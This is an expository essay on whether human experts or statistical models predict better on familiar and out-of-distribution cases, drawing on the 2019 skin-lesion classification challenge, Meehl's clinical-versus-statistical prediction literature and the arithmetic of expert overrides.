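# Experts and statistical models on unfamiliar cases: who does better, and how to test whether either recognises them

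## What counts as an unfamiliar case, and for whom

A statistical model often predicts better than a human expert when both judge cases like the ones the model was built from. By the early 1950s, psychologists were comparing clinicians with simple formulas, meaning fixed statistical rules that turn recorded facts about a case into a prediction. Researchers now make similar comparisons between experts and image classifiers or language models. It is much less clear which predicts better when a case falls outside the material the model was built from, and whether the expert or the model can tell that it does.

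A scar is an unfamiliar case for a skin classifier trained only on images of other conditions. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which maintains a public archive of skin photographs, invited teams to build classifiers from 25,331 images of eight conditions, including moles, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The test images also included scars, which are not among the eight. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, report that the 25 best algorithms on average labelled 44% of the scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink. The algorithms put only 10% in a ninth category meant for anything outside the training data. A classifier with only the eight categories would have to label every scar as one of them, because its eight probabilities always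 add up to one.

Experts and models can be compared on three things: accuracy on familiar cases, meaning the eight diseases; accuracy on unfamiliar ones, such as the scar; and whether they notice that a case is unfamiliar. In the skin challenge, the algorithms beat the dermatologists on most of the trained diseases and roughly tied with them on one, but the dermatologists did better on the images from outside the training data, so accuracy on familiar cases is a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Recognition means signalling that a case lies outside one's experience, whatever answer one gives. A classifier might mislabel an image as "basal cell carcinoma" and still flag that it resembles nothing in the training data, while a doctor might guess an odd rash correctly without noticing that it was odd. Abstention goes a step further than recognition and means declining to answer or passing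 the case to someone else.

### Four ways a case can differ from the training data

A case is in-distribution for a model if it comes from the same population as the model's training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents and tested on other United Nations documents. The test documents are in-distribution even though they were not in the training data. A teenager's text messages would be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the same program because they come from a different population. Distribution shift is the general term for a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

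The following notation distinguishes the kinds of shift. Let x be the input, meaning the recorded facts about a case, such as the pixels of a photograph, and let y be the outcome or label, such as the diagnosis. P(x) describes how often each sort of input occurs, P(y) describes how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is given the input.

If the classifier moves to a clinic with a different camera, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of hospital scanners from different manufacturers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a vision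 model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The model still isn't safe under covariate shift, because training on finite data tends to favour a simple rule that works where training cases were dense, and as Dombrowski and colleagues point out, that rule may do badly where the new cases fall.

Changed frequencies are a different case, in which P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Each disease causes the same symptoms as before, but one has become more common, as in an epidemic. By Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) then changes too, so a patient with the same symptoms has a different probability of having the disease. If the new frequencies are known, the model's probabilities can be corrected by arithmetic, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the procedure. Suppose a model trained where 10% of patients had a disease gives one patient a 50% probability of having it. The starting odds were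 1 to 9 and the final odds are even, so the patient's symptoms multiplied the odds by nine. Where 30% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by nine gives 27 to 7, so the patient's probability should be 79%.

No such repair exists when the relation between inputs and outcome changes (P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same). Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that readers would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, discusses the failure of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels from web searches, as an example of a gradual change of this kind.

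The scar belongs to a not-trained category, meaning a class absent from the training data. P(y = scar) is zero in training and above zero in use, which is formally an extreme change in class frequency. The Bayes correction for such changes doesn't work here, because it only rescales probabilities the model already assigns, and a classifier with eight other classes assigns none to scars.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most take it to mean a new class and only some include changed inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that each standard definition of a type of shift specifies what happens to some of the distributions, but often not to the others. A claim that a system "detects OOD inputs" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which inputs count as OOD.

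Only some kinds of unfamiliarity can be noticed from a single case. A scar, or a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, is visible in the case itself. When frequencies have changed, each patient looks like some patient in the training data, and only a tally over many patients reveals the change. When only P(y|x) has changed, a tally of inputs doesn't reveal it either, and somebody has to find out the outcomes. A test of whether experts or models recognise unfamiliar cases one at a time therefore has to use changed inputs or categories the model was not trained on. The other two kinds require monitoring over time, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that the response to them is to retrain or withdraw the model rather than set one case aside.

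### Unfamiliar to whom

Whether a case is "out-of-distribution" for a model or a person depends on their exposure history, meaning what they had seen before the test. The same image can therefore be familiar to one and unfamiliar to the other. A scar may be new to a classifier but routine for a dermatologist, although the dermatologist may still misidentify it from a photograph. Conversely, a model trained on images from forty hospitals may have seen thousands of examples of a tropical infection that a dermatologist in Vienna has never seen.

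A developer can list a model's training images, but there is no such record of what a dermatologist has seen in twenty years of patients, textbooks and colleagues' stories. This is the first objection to existing comparisons in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026): people have no "finite, controlled" training distribution, so it is unclear what out-of-distribution (OOD) means for them. Most studies therefore define unfamiliarity for the model alone. If experts then do better on the "unfamiliar" cases, it may be because they have seen such cases before. That would still matter to a hospital choosing between experts and a model, but it would reflect the experts' broader experience and would not show that people cope better with novelty.

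Even a model's training history needs checking. The ninth category in the skin challenge was described as "not trained" because the organisers' training data didn't cover it. One team gathered its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train a detector for that category, so the description was not strictly true of that team's data.

### Unfamiliar, rare and difficult

A rare case can be familiar to a model. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* reports that the 2019 training images included 12,875 moles and 253 vascular lesions, a ratio of about fifty to one. Vascular lesions are therefore rare in that collection but still in-distribution. Algorithms also did better on them than on actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, which has more than three times as many images in the collection (867). Combalia and colleagues found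 that the median accuracy across all submitted algorithms was 44% for vascular lesions and 30% for actinic keratosis. Rarity matters in a different way in the broken-leg case, where a rare fact left out of a formula overturns its prediction.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to separate the properties. For a car developed for European roads, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain the car was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training set may hold too few pictures for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a third, well-represented sign because of how its developers tuned the training. Hodge and colleagues call all three out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to the model. Under the definition used above, only the Chinese sign is OOD, and the other two are in-distribution cases that the model handles badly.

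Difficulty and unfamiliarity are different things for people as well. Rohlfs describes an image of a lion on a city block. Hardly anyone has seen such a thing, but everyone can name the animal, though some popular image classifiers get it wrong. A badly blurred photograph of a cat contains nothing new, yet nobody can make it out. Xu and colleagues propose a scale for human OOD that takes human accuracy on distorted pictures, subtracts accuracy on undistorted ones (both on a log-odds scale), and divides by the standard deviation for the undistorted pictures. The blurred cat would get an extreme score and the lion a score near zero, which would be the wrong order if the scale were read as a measure of unfamiliarity. The scale measures difficulty, which suits its purpose of comparing human and model errors at matched difficulty.

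Researchers who study model uncertainty call these two sources of doubt epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited or incomplete training data, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data removes (Manchingal, 2025, *Epistemic Deep Learning*). The classifier's trouble with scars is epistemic because more pictures of scars would fix it, whereas the doubt about the blurred cat picture is aleatoric because more pictures of cats would not make it clearer.

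A model can be right about an unfamiliar case. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor as a function that returns 1 for every case outside the training distribution and 0 for every case inside it. This definition doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the monitor would flag an OOD image that the model classifies correctly and pass an in-distribution image that it gets wrong.

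### Four basic measures

The hit rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that a person or model flags as unfamiliar. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that they wrongly flag. Suppose a dermatologist sees 20 unfamiliar images and 80 familiar ones, and flags 15 of the unfamiliar images and 8 of the familiar ones. The hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since flagging every image would give a hit rate of 100%.

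Models usually produce a score instead of a yes or no, so the two rates depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. Suppose three unfamiliar images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for strangeness and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. What an AUROC measures depends on which cases count as "positive". In most medical papers these are the cases with the disease, and a high AUROC for telling cancer from healthy tissue doesn't show whether the model can tell a scar from the eight diseases.

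Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident by 25 points if 55 are. A model that is well calibrated on familiar cases may not be on unfamiliar ones. An eight-way classifier with no category for scars is wrong about every scar, so any confidence it reports on them is too high.

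### What a score on familiar cases can establish

Machine-learning researchers call any model output a prediction. Philosophers of science use the word more narrowly, saying that a theory predicts evidence it was not built to fit and merely accommodates evidence it was built to fit. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply this distinction to models and conclude that a correct output on an in-distribution case is an accommodation, even if that case was not in the training data.

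They argue that training picks one setting of the model's parameters because that setting captures patterns across the training data. A new image from the same source has the same patterns, so in the relevant sense the model was built to get it right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image shares only some of the patterns, so a correct answer there is part accommodation and part prediction, and a correct answer on an image that shared none would be luck.

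To illustrate, they trained a small image network from scratch to find breast-cancer metastases in lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. On held-out slides from that hospital, its AUROC for metastasis was 0.98. On 34,904 image patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, it was 0.94. A network that relied on peculiarities of the first hospital's slides could have done just as well on the held-out slides, so only the second figure is evidence that the network learned something about metastasis itself.

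They also measured how far each case lay from the training data, using the average distance to its nearest training images in the network's internal representation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At the second hospital, errors lay farther out than correct answers, with median distances of 0.19 and 0.11 when ten neighbours were used. But correctly classified patches from the first hospital's held-out slides lay almost exactly as far from the training data as those from the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this to support their view that even OOD successes are mostly accommodation. It also means that the second hospital was a mild shift, so the drop of 0.04 there is weak evidence about how a model would do on cases as unfamiliar to it as a scar is to the skin classifier.

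One objection is that the argument would wrongly imply that general relativity did not predict the bending of starlight, because the theory also drew on gravitational facts that Einstein already had. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that principles which did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle, also constrained the theory, whereas a network's answers rest almost entirely on patterns in its training data. That seems a fair reply, but someone who thinks "built to fit" should refer to particular cases can still call a network's success on held-out cases a prediction.

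The consequence for benchmarks is the same whichever word is used. Many benchmarks split one collection at random into a training part and a test part. If Pizzochero and Ratti are right, beating experts on such a split shows that the model fits that collection, but we can't tell from the score whether it learned features of the disease or of the hospital. That may be enough for a clinic whose patients keep coming from the same population. To support a broader claim, researchers need to test the model on cases from sources it was not trained on, score those cases separately, and measure how much they differ from the training data.

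A case can be newer than a model's training data and still be similar to it. Pizzochero and Ratti tested a protein model on sequences that entered a database in 2026, five years after the model's training data ended. Most were still close to older sequences, because most new entries are relatives of old ones. Where a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot establish whether a test case is in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD).

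## Checking a claim that a model beats experts on familiar cases

Much of the evidence that models beat experts comes from psychology. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have since added more than a hundred. In a typical study, experts and a formula both predict which of a few outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and the researchers compare how often each was right.

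Before relying on such a count, a reader should check how the researchers chose the cases, what the experts and the model each knew about them, who decided the correct answers, which experts took part, and which score the researchers averaged.

### Five checks

The experts and the model should predict the same cases, including the hard ones. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but were undecided about many of the men. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting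 failure. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives figures for two psychiatrists that look a little better for the count. Its predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. These percentages leave out the men the psychiatrists were undecided about. If those were the hardest cases, the psychiatrists would have done worse on the whole group.

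The mix of cases also affects accuracy. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that the officers were right 74% of the time and a formula 82%. Far fewer than half of a bank's customers normally go bankrupt, so neither figure shows how accurate the officers or the formula would be on a bank's usual customers. Dawes and colleagues also credit the 82% to earlier studies by Beaver and Deacon, so it is worth checking whether the formula and the officers judged the same firms.

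A formula also has to be tested on cases that its developers did not use to build it. With enough adjustable weights, a formula will match chance patterns in the data used to build it and then do worse on new data. Burgess largely avoided this problem because he chose his 21 facts in advance and gave them all the same weight.

Meehl's main ground rule was that both sides should have the same information. In many studies they don't, and it is usually the expert who has more. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus several other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. Extra information can't explain why the counsellors lost,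 so the result is clear, but it would have been much less clear if they had won. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system named APACHE-II. He may have been better at weighing the facts, or he may have learned something from the examination that the scoring system lacked. Dawes and colleagues add that a later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgement.

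In a reader study, experts judge a fixed set of cases, often the same set given to a model. A dermatologist who sees only a photograph has the same information as the classifier, so the study is a fair test of which judges photographs better. In a clinic, she can also touch the skin and ask how long the spot has been there, so losing the reader study doesn't show that she would lose in the clinic.

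The next thing to check is who decided the correct answers. In a 1941 study, Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and the hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts. A staff meeting later judged how each patient had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' forecasts influenced those judgements, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Even so, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, against 45% for the psychiatrists.

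Sometimes the experts' own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In the late 1970s, Carroll and colleagues followed up prisoners whom the Pennsylvania parole board had released. About a quarter failed on parole within a year. The parole interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with the outcomes (0.06 at most), while a formula using three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22. But the board had refused parole in about 15% of its decisions, and nobody can know how those prisoners would have behaved. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks, who then stayed in prison. A prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, as when nurses take precautions with a patient whom a psychiatrist expects to be violent.

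Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new excuse of this kind for each study and offer no data for any of them. That is a good reason not to dismiss the whole literature, but the excuse may well be true of the particular study someone has to judge.

The experts in these studies ranged from people with no relevant experience to specialists with many years of it, but Grove and Meehl found that experience and training made little difference to how well experts did against formulas. A reader should still check whether the study reports the average expert or the best one. If researchers test five clinicians and then pick the most accurate, some of that clinician's lead will be luck, and the researchers can only measure how much by testing the clinician on a second set of cases.

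The last thing to check is how the predictions were scored. Counting correct answers gives every error the same weight, but errors about parole or cancer are rarely equally bad. The choice of outcome also changes the size of the gap between model and experts. The Pennsylvania interviewers couldn't predict who would fail on parole, but among parolees convicted of new crimes, their ratings of "assaultive potential" correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime. A yes-or-no record of past heroin use still did better, at 0.45.

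### What the reviews found

Grove and Meehl say that the formula matched or beat the experts in all of the roughly 20 studies in Meehl's book. Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the experts, but a later critic found that its statistics were inflated and that it should have been a tie.

Grove then led a much larger review, which he and Meehl summarised in 1996 and which he published in full with four other co-authors in 2000. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. For each study the reviewers took the median difference between expert and formula, and they called the result a tie unless the difference was at least 0.1 on a common scale. A clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time differ by about that much. So do correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. (Recht describes the threshold as five percentage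 points, which is too low.)

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental-health practitioners from 56 years of research. The shares below are for the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample, as Recht reports them.

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
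| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The two reviews probably share many studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Grove's team left out studies that reported a "not significant" difference without giving figures. Most of those would presumably have counted as ties, so the true share may be higher than 47%.

A table of wins doesn't show how large the average advantage is. Ægisdóttir and colleagues describe the overall difference as "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In individual studies, the advantage ranges from 8 percentage points for the bankruptcies to 36 for electroshock. According to Recht, large wins in Grove's review were much more common for formulas than for experts.

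Eight of Grove's 136 studies favoured the expert. The reviewers had hoped to find a field in which experts do better, but the eight had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. That is plausible, though eight studies are too few to rule out a real exception in some narrow field. Grove and Meehl also count ties in the formula's favour because a formula costs less to use. Lower cost is a reasonable argument for using the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts better.

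### Why formulas win

Researchers can split an expert's judgements into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of the recorded facts. The second is a consistent departure from that sum, which might reflect intuition about how the facts combine. The third is random variation, which occurs when the same expert gives a different answer to the same file on another day. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted sum is consistently related to the outcomes.

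Random variation in an expert's judgements lowers their accuracy by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a clinician's weighted sum would correlate 0.40 with the outcome, but accounts for only 64% of the variance in her judgements, and the rest is noise. Her actual judgements then correlate with the outcome at 0.40 multiplied by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.32. If she applied her weights consistently, the correlation would rise to 0.40.

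Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had used a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis. He fitted an equation to each clinician's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the equation was more accurate than the clinician for 26 of the 29, while Grove and Meehl say all 29. The equations did better because they applied each clinician's own policy the same way every time.

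In the exception that Dawes discusses, Libby's loan officers classified an average of 44.4 of the 60 firms correctly, against 43.3 for the equations fitted to their judgements. Goldberg pointed out that some of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. When he rescaled those ratios and refitted the equations, 72% of the equations were more accurate than the loan officers whose judgements they were fitted to.

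Experts also weigh the facts poorly. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists looked at biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them, so a good formula still depends on experts.

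Third, a formula makes proper use of base rates, meaning how common each outcome is. In the Pennsylvania study, about 25% of parolees failed, and the formula's correlation with the outcomes was 0.22. If that correlation applies to failure, a man whose record is one standard deviation worse than average has a predicted failure rate of about 35%. At two standard deviations the rate is about 44%, so he is still more likely to succeed than fail. An interviewer who sees a bad record and predicts failure will usually be wrong. The formula stays close to the base rate because its data already reflect the effects of events nobody could foresee, such as a parolee running into old friends in his first week out.

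These explanations fit tasks such as predicting parole outcomes and college grades, where much of the outcome depends on later events and the useful facts can mostly be combined by adding them. They fit less well for photographs and scans, where the pattern itself may matter more than any list of features.

### Equal weights

A formula can beat an expert even without good weights. Dawes predicted the faculty's later ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon from three facts: their score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), their undergraduate grade average, and how selective their college had been. When he estimated the best weights from half the students and tested them on the other half, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty's ratings. When he put the three facts on a common scale and added them, the correlation was 0.48. For the admissions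 committee's ratings, it was 0.19.

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so this study alone doesn't show that adding up three numbers beats a committee. The study is persuasive mainly because so many others have similar results.

Dawes offers two applicants as an example. Ann (the names are added here) has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and Ben has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be useless because the GRE scores would swamp the grades. But serious applicants have GRE scores between 500 and 800 and grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so each number can become a position within its range:

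| Applicant | GRE | Grades | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Ben comes out ahead. He would stay ahead under any weighting that gave the GRE less than about 63% of the total, so getting the weights somewhat wrong wouldn't change the decision.

The same thing happens across a whole group. Suppose two facts have a correlation of 0.5, and one analyst adds them equally while another counts the first double. Their totals have a correlation of 0.98. When the facts are mostly positively correlated, almost any sensible weights produce nearly the same ranking of people.

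Estimated weights, however, contain sampling error. Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases per fact before they do better than equal weights on new cases. Half of the Oregon sample gave about 18 cases per fact, so it isn't surprising that estimated weights had no advantage there. To use equal weights, somebody still has to choose relevant facts, know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and put them on a common scale. In Grove's review, unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas, perhaps because the raw scores weren't on a common scale.

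### Does averaging decide the winner in advance?

Recht accepts the evidence but argues that the contest is "rigged". He says statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score over recorded outcomes.

His argument starts with a group of people who have the same recorded facts, x. Let q be the share of them for whom the event happens, and let p be the predicted probability. By the rules of the comparison, everyone in the group must get the same prediction because their records are identical. If S(p, 1) is the score when the event happens and S(p, 0) is the score when it doesn't, the group's average score is

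q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The best prediction therefore depends only on q and on the scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The average score for a prediction p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. If seven out of ten such men reoffend, the best prediction for each is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average. Predicting 100% for all of them scores 0.30. Since the best prediction is the rate in the group, the natural way to estimate it is to count what happened to similar people in the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best method.

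The mathematics is right, but it proves less than he suggests. It shows that the best possible prediction from a set of recorded facts is a rate, but not that a particular formula will come closer to that rate than an expert will. A formula built from too few cases might not come closer, and one built from older cases might estimate a rate that no longer holds.

The argument also holds only if people with identical records must get identical predictions. In most of the studies in Grove's review, the clinicians had more information than the formula and could give such people different predictions. In Meehl's broken-leg case, for example, the extra information is that a man who usually sees a film on Fridays has broken his leg. If an interviewer could pick out which seven of the ten men would reoffend, her average Brier score would be zero, far better than the formula's 0.21. Experts could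 therefore have won most of these contests, and the studies are informative because the experts usually didn't.

Meehl and Dawes spent years answering a related complaint, that averages are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl give a good reply using two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with one. A prisoner who must play Russian roulette once should choose the second, although he will never be part of an average. The same reasoning applies to a patient who asks how often an operation works.

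The revolver example doesn't address Recht's further worry that a family doctor or a trial judge may care about things nobody records, which a comparison of recorded outcomes would miss. How much this matters depends on the outcome being predicted. For Hodgkin's disease, survival time is close to what patients care about. Faculty ratings of graduate students are a much poorer measure of a good career, so a formula that beats experts at predicting the ratings may not beat them at predicting careers. Dawes himself says that what an admissions committee would really like to predict has no precise definition and would take at least 20 years to measure.

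Recht also points out that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers and information that a machine can read. In 1954 that excluded most of a patient's file. Language models can now process written medical records, so the claim may cover many more tasks, but each still needs its own comparison between the model and experts.

### New people from the same population

Most of these studies tested formulas on cases from the same population they were built on. Grove and Meehl expect formulas to keep their lead in a different population too. They argue that a formula that is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. They add that clinicians also trained on other people's patients, so their judgement may be no better suited to a new population.

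The figures of 20% and 10% are only an illustration. Grove and Meehl say they know of no evidence that moving a formula to a new setting eliminates its lead, but that doesn't show the lead survives. They also assume that the new patients are not "extremely unlike" the old ones, which is reasonable for two psychiatric clinics but fails for the scars in the skin challenge.

Under milder shifts, when the best weights differ considerably between two populations, an unweighted sum usually does better in the second population than weights estimated in the first. Dawes's finding is therefore useful for more than saving effort, since an unweighted sum depends less on the original data.

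Some researchers did test a formula on later cases. Dawes had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the Oregon committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some from below it who had other strengths. The committee didn't notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. But the change in cases was small, since these applicants were applying to the same department a year later. The test also measured whether the formula agreed with the committee, not whether the applicants would have done well as students.

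In a 1980 study of 82 law schools over three years, Rubin predicted students' grades with weights that lay between each school's own estimates and the average for all schools. On new data, these weights generally did better than either the school's weights from the year before or the overall average. Dawes and colleagues cite this result against the objection that formulas are too rigid for a changing world. It answers the objection where outcomes keep arriving and someone uses them to update the formula, but not for the first patient with a condition that was absent from the formula's data.

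It is less clear how quickly an unrevised formula goes out of date. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no general finding on this. Recht says medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years, but the study he cites is about recommendations in clinical guidelines. He also says if new people's outcomes are completely unlike past experience, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck". The studies in these reviews include too few such people to confirm this.

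These comparisons also cannot show whether experts recognise an unfamiliar case. Grove's team excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement but the formula had to answer every time, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. In others, the team treated "maybe" as halfway between yes and no. Both choices make sense for comparing accuracy, but they discard or relabel the answers of any clinician who held back because she had never seen a similar patient.

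## Deciding when an expert should overrule a formula

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts on familiar cases, but no formula includes every fact that could matter. Letting experts override a formula, by replacing its prediction with their own, is an obvious safeguard for unfamiliar cases because they may notice something the formula's developers never recorded. Whether overrides improve accuracy depends on how often experts replace predictions that were right.

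### The broken leg

Meehl's broken-leg case comes from a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, using facts such as his age, academic field and introversion. The equation gives one professor a 0.90 probability of going. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now predict he will stay at home. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and nobody in the sociologist's sample had one.

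Meehl agreed that the sociologist should overrule the equation, but he thought the example was too easy to guide clinical practice. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken. Experience shows that a broken leg keeps people at home, and hardly anything else about the professor could cancel the effect. The reasoning needs no theory beyond common sense.

A therapist might overrule a formula because a patient's dream suggests hidden anger, which she expects to make him quit treatment. But another therapist might read the dream differently, and an angry patient might stay in order to argue. Nobody has counted how often such dreams come before a patient quits. Meehl advised experts to overrule the formula when the facts are as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

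A probability of 0.90 that the professor goes means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, staying at home becomes the better prediction only if the new fact is more than nine times as common among similar people who stay at home as among those who go. A broken leg easily passes that test. Suppose a cold is three times as common among those who stay at home. The odds are then 9 to 3, so a professor with a cold still has a 75% chance of going. Overruling the equation for every cold would make the predictions worse, even though a cold is relevant.

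### When overrides raise accuracy

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and an expert overrides n of them. Let a be the formula's accuracy on those n cases. If the expert had left them alone, na would have been right. An override turns each right answer into a wrong one and each wrong answer into a right one, so n(1 − a) are right afterwards. The change in the number of correct predictions is

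n(1 − a) − na = n(1 − 2a).

This is positive only when a is below one half, so overrides help only if the formula is wrong on more than half of the cases the expert picks out, however accurate it is overall.

Suppose a formula gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong because they are broken-leg cases, and is right on 80% of the other 980. An expert spots all 20 broken-leg cases and overrules the formula on them, but she also overrules it on 100 ordinary cases in which she has no special insight.

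| Cases | Number | Right before overrides | Right after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-leg cases, overridden | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary cases, overridden | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary cases, left alone | 880 | 704 | 704 |
| Total | 1,000 | 784 | 744 |

She loses 40 correct answers overall, even though she caught every case that called for an override. Each needless override loses 0.6 of a correct answer on average (0.8 lost and 0.2 gained), so the 20 she gained from justified overrides can offset 33 needless ones. She would break even at a false-alarm rate of 3.4% on the ordinary cases, but hers was about 10%.

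The more accurate the formula, the fewer mistaken exceptions an expert can make without doing worse than the formula alone. If the formula were right on 95% of ordinary cases, she could make only 22, and if it were right on 60%, she could make 100. If she caught only half of the broken legs, she could make half as many mistaken exceptions.

The condition for overruling a formula changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose wrongly releasing a prisoner is three times as bad as wrongly detaining him, and let a be the probability that the formula is right. If the formula recommends release, overruling it is worthwhile when 3(1 − a) is greater than a, which means a is below 0.75. If it recommends detention, overruling it is worthwhile only when a is below 0.25.

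When there are more than two possible answers, an expert can be right to reject the formula's answer and still choose a wrong one. If the expert's accuracy on the overridden cases is b, overriding changes the number of correct answers by n(b − a). Scars in the skin challenge are an extreme example, because a classifier that can only answer with the eight diseases it was trained on gets every scar wrong. Since a is zero for scars, a dermatologist can't lower accuracy by overruling the classifier on one. She lowers it when she mistakes one of the eight diseases for a scar and overrules a correct answer. So even for a category the classifier wasn't trained on, the value of overrides depends on how well experts can tell which cases are unfamiliar.

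### Experts who already know the formula's answer

Early studies suggest that experts make too many exceptions. In one study in Meehl's 1954 book, Melton asked 14 counsellors to predict the first-year grades of 543 college students. The counsellors interviewed each student for about an hour and had more test results than the equation used. According to Meehl's account, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could have been due to chance. When counsellors saw the equation's prediction first, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was only borderline significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weakest counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

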